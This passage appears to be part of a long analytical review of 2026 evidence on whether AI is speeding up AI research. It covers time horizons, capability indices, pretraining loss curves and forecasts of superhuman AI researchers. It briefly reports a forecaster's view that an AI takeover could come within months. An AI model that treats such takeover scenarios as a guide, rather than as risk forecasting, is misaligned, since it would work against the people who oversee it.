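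It is less clear how far the horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from capability scores gives the best models of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central figure of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

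Part of this gap may come from the 80% standard. If more than a fifth of real requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or a missing file, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. Some forecasts treat a benchmark horizon as the length of project that a company can hand over to AI, but the gap is still a good reason not to do so.

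### Capability scores and the dispute over Mythos

The public ECI also began rising faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found an acceleration in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on this kind of set-up. If so, some of the acceleration in the other measures comes from what developers chose to train for, and it may not extend to abilities they neglected.

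When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, people disagreed about whether progress had sped up again. Todd read Anthropic's own index as showing six months of progress in two. Outsiders estimated a score of about 161 on the public ECI, roughly on trend. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that these results don't really conflict, because the outsiders had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale. Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but roughly on the trend for the best models from all companies, as we would expect if Anthropic had been behind and caught up.

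A single model's score is limited evidence about the trend. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157, a range equal to almost six months of progress at the recent frontier rate of 16.6 points a year. Results from later internal models suggest that Mythos Preview was more than a one-off, but they also fit well with dprkay's proposal of a jump followed by a moderately steeper trend.

Todd considers several causes for the jump and finds two most plausible: a fluke that includes some catching up, and an unusually large training run. AI's help with the research seems too small to explain the jump, because the model available at the time was Opus 4.6 or older.

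A larger training run could easily explain it. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. In the relationship Cunningham and colleagues use, 2.7 times the compute goes with 6.5 more ECI points, so five times the compute would add about 10.5 points. Six months of progress on Anthropic's old trend would add only about 7.5. However, the price is an uncertain measure of the model's size, because it may also reflect high demand or a wide profit margin.

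Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). He attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the Mythos models to have used more. McCandlish's statement is good evidence that ever larger training runs don't explain Anthropic's recent progress as a whole, though it doesn't resolve the dispute about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic could nearly settle by publishing that model's training compute.

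### OpenAI's loss data

Pretraining loss measures a model at an earlier stage of its development. A base model goes through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

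AI companies normally keep these figures secret, but Pachocki published OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) because the need for shared safety measures seemed to outweigh the help to competitors. The data cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code, held out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

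Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second, after a break in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The ratio is much less certain than the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts it at about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The first line also covers two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Compared with that plateau alone, the new rate could be dozens of times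 as fast. The ratio therefore depends mostly on how slowly loss fell before the break.

Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer covers the same text with 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 5% even if the model is no better or worse. That could hide some progress in 2024, but it couldn't cause a break in 2026.

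Ord raises the more worrying possibility that newer models do better on this test because companies now train them on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found little sign of this in 19 open-weight models, because their losses on code, web text and other data were closely related. But OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and outsiders can't test its base models on anything else.

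### Why loss should have fallen more slowly

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as companies train with more compute. A standard form is:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is effective compute, which means training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A and α are constants. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, and it is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the gap between L and E by the same fraction, so the absolute reduction in loss gets smaller each time.

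Suppose the floor is 0.5, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 10% of the remaining distance to it, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. (Fourfold annual growth in compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency would give twelvefold.) Starting from GPT-4's 0.91 in early 2023, loss falls by 0.041 in the first year, 0.037 in the second, 0.033 in the third and 0.030 in the fourth. Loss therefore falls more slowly each year even though effective compute grows exponentially. With these numbers, a fall of 0.156 in one year from a loss of 0.90 would take a nearly 50,000-fold increase in effective compute. If each tenfold increase removed 20% of the distance, the same fall would still take about a 160-fold increase.

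No company plausibly made that much progress from scratch in a year. But in the same example, the plateau looks as strange as the fall. On the steady path, loss would have reached about 0.80 by early 2026 and 0.77 by early 2027. OpenAI's models were mostly still near 0.90 at the end of 2025 and then reached about 0.76 within a year, roughly where the steady path would have put them. In the version with 20%, the steady path reaches about 0.67 by early 2027, and OpenAI would still be behind. The parameters are invented, but they show how a company that stalls and then catches up can produce a huge acceleration without getting ahead of the old trend.

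### A backlog of research and chips

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI did stall and catch up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its researchers kept finding improvements and it kept acquiring chips, but it had no successful large training run in which to use them. Then OpenAI fixed the problem. A model known internally as Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. A few progressively larger training runs could then have put the spare chips to use. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for the largest runs, since outsiders think these take three or four months.

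*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same mechanism in a different setting. If companies agreed to limit pretraining, their researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that nobody could use. A company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly, perhaps almost to its original trend.

gw calls the backlog the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. It deserves that status, because it explains both the plateau and the fall, while a sudden contribution from AI would explain only the fall. GPT-4.5 is a slight complication. OpenAI released it in early 2025 with a loss of about 0.876, so the company could get below the plateau by training a larger model. But GPT-5.2, which came out later that year, was back near GPT-4's level, which suggests that OpenAI had not found a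 practical way to build on that success.

AI may still have helped clear the backlog faster, since coding agents could have found the faults in OpenAI's training runs or made it quicker to test old ideas. But Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that AI had not already brought one about in 2026.

The two accounts make different predictions:

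| | A backlog released at once | AI speeding up the research |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in 2027 | Falls more slowly once the backlog runs out | Keeps falling fast, or even faster |
| Origin of the new methods | Mostly people, before 2026 | Largely AI, in 2026 |
| OpenAI's training compute | Jumps around the time of the break | Need not jump |
| Companies that never stalled | Little or no break | A similar break, if they use AI as heavily |

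The first prediction may be testable soon. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss fell by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in five or six months. In the steady example, where the floor is 0.5 and loss moves 10% closer to it each year, this would take between two and a half and three and a half years.

A continued fast fall in pretraining loss wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because OpenAI could also be using far more chips. Four training runs would help to separate the effect of more chips from that of better methods, with the old and new methods each tested at the old and new compute budgets. If the old methods did nearly as well as the new ones on the larger budget, most of the improvement would have come from the extra chips. If the new methods did much better even on the old budget, OpenAI could check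 its records to see when its staff discovered each improvement and how much AI contributed. Small runs would be cheaper but might miss improvements that, like the transformer, help only at scale.

### Anthropic's curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026, in reply to Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

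This fits the backlog account quite well. Anthropic also used coding agents heavily, so if agents had caused most of OpenAI's break, we would expect Anthropic's curve to bend about as sharply.

But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain the bend in Anthropic's curve. AI could have caused a moderate acceleration there, but so could a larger training run or a good year for Anthropic's human researchers. McCandlish's statement about compute doesn't settle this, because it covers only released models and the lowest point on the curve is an internal system. A loss curve from a company that had neither stalled nor used agents much would help most. If its loss also fell faster in 2026, agents would be an unlikely cause.

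### Why capability scores didn't jump when loss fell

If OpenAI's base models suddenly got much better in 2026, its finished models should have too. But Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break at that time. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation: models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens (the text they write while working through a problem), so a model can get better at this and score higher on benchmarks with almost no change in its base model's loss.

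*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Faisal puts both losses between 0.902 and 0.904 and says the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. A 22-point gain would be about 16 months of progress at the public frontier's rate, but that gain does not appear in the loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

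A lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens at constant loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026, a model released a year later than another with the same loss scored 6.9 ECI points higher on average. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. That share could be quite different at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would have to be close to zero for loss alone to be a good measure of progress.

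If the METR researchers are right, gains from different stages of training could add up to a steady trend. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year. In 2025, better reasoning contributes 13 points and better base models contribute 2. In 2026, reasoning contributes 5 and base models 10, so the total stays the same even though the contribution from base models has grown fivefold. The METR note offers this only as a possible explanation, and METR describes its notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. The explanation could be tested by giving every model the same small allowance of output tokens. If it is correct, scores under that limit should start to rise faster in 2026. A simpler possibility is that a modest break exists but doesn't stand out yet, since the indices are noisy and there are only a few months of data.

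### From a faster trend to its cause

Coding agents did not cause the 2024 acceleration, so progress can double in speed without them. This makes another doubling less remarkable, including the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. As nostalgebraist points out, the frontier as a whole hasn't sped up twice. If AI had doubled the pace on top of the 2024 acceleration, the best models would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024.

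A result is much less useful for choosing between causes that all predict it. Suppose we initially think a backlog and AI-driven research are equally likely explanations for OpenAI's break. If the chance of a fall like the one in 2026 was 60% with a backlog and 80% with AI-driven research, seeing it raises the probability of AI-driven research only from 50% to 57%. Another year at the same pace would be far more informative. If the chance of such a year were 15% with a backlog and 70% with AI-driven research, the probability would then rise to 86%. These numbers are illustrative, and they ignore the possibility that OpenAI just bought more chips. OpenAI could largely settle whether that was the cause today by publishing the training compute of the 13 models.

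## How forecasters reason from the partial evidence

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI much closer, mostly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. To get from that estimate to a date, forecasters have to work out how much AI is helping researchers, how soon it could replace them, and whether progress would keep speeding up afterwards. The public evidence barely tests the assumptions this requires.

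### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra works backwards from the doubling to the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. The steps amount to this formula:

U = (1 + (s − 1) / w)^(1/θ)

Here s is how many times faster overall progress has become, and w is the share of earlier progress that came from better algorithms instead of more training compute. θ (theta) is the weight of labour, as opposed to experiment compute, in finding those algorithms. U is how many times more productive the researchers have to be.

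The term in brackets is the speed-up in algorithms, which Cotra puts at two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, θ is 0.5, and researchers have to be four to nine times as productive to achieve that speed-up.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption | Required uplift |
|---|---|
| Progress doubles, algorithms supplied half of it, labour has a weight of 0.5 | 9 |
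| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 39 |
| Overall progress is 1.3 times as fast | 2.6 |
| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 25 |
| Experiment compute is at twice its trend level | 4.5 |

With a labour weight of 0.3, the formula gives almost exactly the 40-fold uplift that Anthropic said in April would be needed for a doubling. Cotra and Anthropic could therefore disagree about only one part of the formula, which is how much experiments limit research.

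Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find, but this adjustment could be much larger. Suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research effort has to triple for each threefold gain in efficiency. At three times the old pace, efficiency grows 27-fold a year, so effort has to grow 27-fold too. Hiring and new chips provide threefold growth, so AI has to provide the remaining ninefold. If labour has only half the weight, uplift has to grow by the square of nine, which is 81-fold a year or threefold every three months. An uplift of nine would have to reach 27 after three months at the new pace. Cotra says that substantially more or less than ten is plausible.

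Cotra illustrates an uplift of ten by imagining that researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside, so they think, read, talk and code ten times as fast. Giving each of them nine assistants would achieve much less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first accepts a sevenfold uplift but then finds such figures implausible. By Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold uplift makes research 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55). A company would have to lose 91% of its experiment compute to slow down by the same factor. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of that compute, or by a similar calculation 98% of its researchers, to losing its AI models. Tadepalli suspects few people at Anthropic would agree.

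OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3 over GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, was already useful, so the uplift over working without AI is larger. If GPT-5.2 provided a twofold uplift, for example, the total would be about 2.6, which is close to Kwa's estimate for Anthropic and still far from ten.

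Tadepalli also objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI helped no more than before. One could call this speedup an indirect effect of AI, but it wouldn't carry over to a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, which is the kind most takeoff models describe.

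### The AI Futures Project's model before November

The AI Futures Project simulates AI progress forwards to see when it passes certain milestones. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI company automates its own research. The group's nearest milestone is the Automated Coder, AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

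The original version of the current model used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. The forecasters chose a task length at which they thought AI could do all coding, extended the trend to that length, and estimated how much effective compute this would take. The simulation then projected when a company would reach that amount. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), this version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point.

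The chosen task length strongly affects the forecast. In April 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo cut it from three years of human work to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. Together with newer data and the faster doubling time, the cut helped move his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

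Nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. The link between measured horizons and real work is also weak. Naam estimates that, at 80% reliability, horizons derived from capability scores are 33 times as long as those the same models achieve on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google.

In August 2026, the group added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. Its favourite uses coding uplift. It assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate:

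months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, has to grow 19-fold. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. If the current uplift were really 1.3, it would take 30 months. If the current uplift were 2 but the doubling time were 3.5 months, it would take 15 months.

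The doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters used longer doubling times, partly because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. But the two survey figures are hard to compare, because the earlier one is a median among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. If the true starting point was 1.5, the gain grew only sixfold.

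The other addition uses revenue. A leading company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so the forecasters guess how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder and estimate when capability will reach the matching ECI level. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on other things, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

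All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they accept that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. In August, they judged that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland thought an old personal forecast of 2030 for superhuman coding looked better than an earlier model's date of December 2028.

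### What changed in November

Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's findings to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of reaching at least that pace by November at under 4%. When the group used its model to reproduce *AI 2027*, progress did not reach that pace until around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). On this measure, actual progress had gone from behind the scenario to five months ahead of it.

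A surprise this large can mean that either the model or the new figure was wrong. Suppose there really was a 4% chance that the true figure was at least 1.7, and that METR would produce such a high estimate 70% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it was lower. The chance that the true figure is at least 1.7 would then be 23%. These inputs are invented, and someone with less faith in the model would start above 4% and end above 23%. But METR's estimate is uncertain enough that it shouldn't completely override what the forecasters believed in August.

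The group then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
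| Use Davidson's simple model of a self-accelerating software loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing and designing experiments. Extending its recent trend gives a date of July or September, depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty about the inputs. For uplift per ECI point, they get December if they assume that staff reports are accurate, and July if they assume that AI automated nothing meaningful until the past year. Most of these methods don't account for any further speed-up from automation. The reported uplift could also be too high, which would push the mid-2028 date later.

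The model draws many combinations of inputs, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves, and simulates a future from each. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. These futures include further automation, and in half of them a SAR arrived by February 2027.

This result depends heavily on equations that had just made a bad prediction. Futures that reach 1.7 unusually early tend to be ones in which AI is already very good at research, so they also tend to reach a SAR soon afterwards. In the median surviving future, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. That may be true, but METR's figure does not establish it.

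If the acceleration came from something the model leaves out, the filter would keep the wrong futures. In August, Brendan Halstead had pointed to one possible cause, a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements that could produce above-trend progress in 2026. The forecast also depends on the speed-up earlier in the year. When the group added a requirement that the AI-driven speed-up be 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the futures that matched only the November figure.

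After weighing everything, the forecasters behind the update all expected a SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. They were not confident about why their model had been so far off, but they considered both different inputs and changes to its structure. One leading explanation concerns how much coding AI helps when it is close to the Automated Coder stage. This would fit the model's history, since its creators had lengthened their forecasts in December 2025 partly by assuming less help from AI at that stage.

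### Davidson's three links

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats when a SAR will arrive and what happens next as separate questions. On the second, Davidson asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI had fully automated research. That depends on how strongly improvements in AI increase research labour, how strongly extra labour increases total research effort, and how strongly extra effort improves AI.

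Davidson thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than expected. Anthropic's models advanced by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, which Davidson would not have expected to produce so much extra labour. The link from effort to capability also looks a bit stronger, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress getting easier. These two conclusions partly trade off. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should think research effort pays off better than it used to, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up, as Tadepalli suspects.

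The link from labour to total effort is only slightly stronger, because a doubling is too small to reveal most bottlenecks. It counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It says little about a bottleneck that would cap progress at several times today's pace. The table compares research speed under two formulas, one without a cap and one with a cap of five times the original speed:

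| Researchers' productivity | Speed without a cap | Speed with a cap of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 10 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 5.0 |

The first formula for research speed is the square root of productivity. The second, 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/productivity), makes labour a poorer substitute for compute and caps the speedup at fivefold. At a tenfold productivity uplift, the second formula gives slightly faster research. Forecasters could not tell the two apart using data from Anthropic's current position, although the first eventually leads to far more rapid progress.

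Davidson also takes seriously the possibility that many algorithmic gains appear only as training runs get larger, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Anthropic's training compute was still growing during METR's assessment, so the measured acceleration doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that finding, so the finding is only weak evidence against this possibility.

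The September calibration by Cunningham and colleagues put the loop below its threshold. To reach it, research had to become about 15% more productive per ECI point, and they roughly estimated the actual gain at 9%. Davidson's first two links determine the 9% figure, and the third affects the 15% figure.

The new evidence doesn't obviously close this gap. Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points in a year. At the threshold of 15% a point, that rise would have made research 58 times as productive. If labour has half the weight, Cotra's tenfold uplift makes research only 3.2 times as productive, or about 4% a point, even assuming there was no uplift a year earlier. Anthropic's points don't exactly match public ECI points, and recent points may be worth more than the average. Davidson's first link is stronger than Davidson had expected, but it may still be too weak to sustain the loop. A stronger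 third link would lower the threshold. If the same effort now produced 1.5 times as much progress, the threshold would fall to about 10%.

A feedback loop below its threshold can also double the pace of progress, as long as staff and chips keep growing. If the loop is at 9% and the threshold is 15%, each point of progress leads to another 0.6 points through AI's help with research. Ten points from outside inputs would lead to six more, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25. Progress would settle at 2.5 times its old pace without becoming self-sustaining. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with the September calibration, but a pace that kept rising well beyond 2.5 times the old rate would be much harder to reconcile with it.

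Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way", and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Full automation would make progress much faster even if the pace then stayed constant.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Erdil and colleagues' estimate for chess engines implied that fully automated research would gradually slow down, which gives some grounds for caution. Tadepalli makes a separate argument about the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything, which the AI Futures Project treats as one more milestone for AI research to reach. Many people with longer timelines think AI would first need data from other fields, which automated AI researchers might not be able to collect quickly. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, so we can't tell from its findings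 whether the later step is easy. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck there plausible but hasn't examined it in depth.

Google DeepMind's recent performance also counts against the faster forecasts. If better internal AI were the main driver of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Instead, Tadepalli notes, DeepMind's latest Gemini models have caught up with many of its competitors' public models, while its results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, so this is only modest evidence against a self-reinforcing lead.

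### Several forecasts, one measurement

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecasts revised after METR's assessment, though by mid-November it could easily have looked as though many forecasters had independently reached the same alarming conclusion. One is from Paul Christiano, who now thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to 12 months. His and Cotra's expectation of a slower takeoff had come up in the 2022 discussion of AI improving AI.

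Cotra, Davidson, and Lifland and colleagues all start from METR's estimate, and Tadepalli disputes what follows from it. Their work overlaps in other ways too. Greenblatt helped Cotra with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the result. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, and Davidson's simple model is one of the methods in the AI Futures Project's update. The update's extrapolations of uplift and automation levels rely on data from Anthropic, so an unusual year at that company could skew several methods at once.

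Counting the same evidence more than once can make a forecaster overconfident. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance of a SAR in 2027 and thinks METR's findings are three times as likely if one is coming as if one isn't. The forecaster should raise the chance to 56%. Mistaking three forecasts based on those findings for three independent, equally strong pieces of evidence would raise it to 92%.

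Much also depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. 凤凰网 notes that published scores support the overall speed-up but that there is far less public evidence for the 80% and the 1.7 derived from it. If AI accounted for only 40%, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.25 (2/1.6) instead of 1.7, and the filtered simulations would have to match a much less surprising number. A single revision by METR could therefore move most of the November forecasts together.

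Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little under 50%. He asks why anyone needed METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. That criticism is fair, because some forecasters had reacted slowly, but METR was the first outsider to check such statements against the company's own records.

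### Opinions from before METR's assessment

Two studies from 2025 predate METR's findings, so they can't have drawn on them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path to this automation, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself.

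They agreed much less about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers have seen more of the relevant work, but they also have incentives to believe it is important.

The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to be interviewed. Many of the 25 were found through papers on self-improvement, an AI safety training programme and recommendations from other participants. The interviews are good evidence that informed people disagreed about an explosion before METR's assessment, but they are not good evidence of how common each view is among AI researchers.

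In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, to make conditional forecasts. For example, they estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Forecasters who answer such questions state in advance how much a result would change their minds, which makes it harder to explain the result away later.

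The question is based on the assumption that AI matches top researchers before the large speed-up. If METR's later estimate is right, Anthropic's pace of progress had already doubled while people still did the most important parts of model training. That would make a threefold speed-up seem more likely once AI matched top researchers, but the doubling would be much weaker evidence for this if it came largely from better training methods.

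Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative.

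This record is a reason to take short timelines more seriously. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because forecasters can underestimate how quickly AI learns to do research and still overestimate how much further progress that research will produce.
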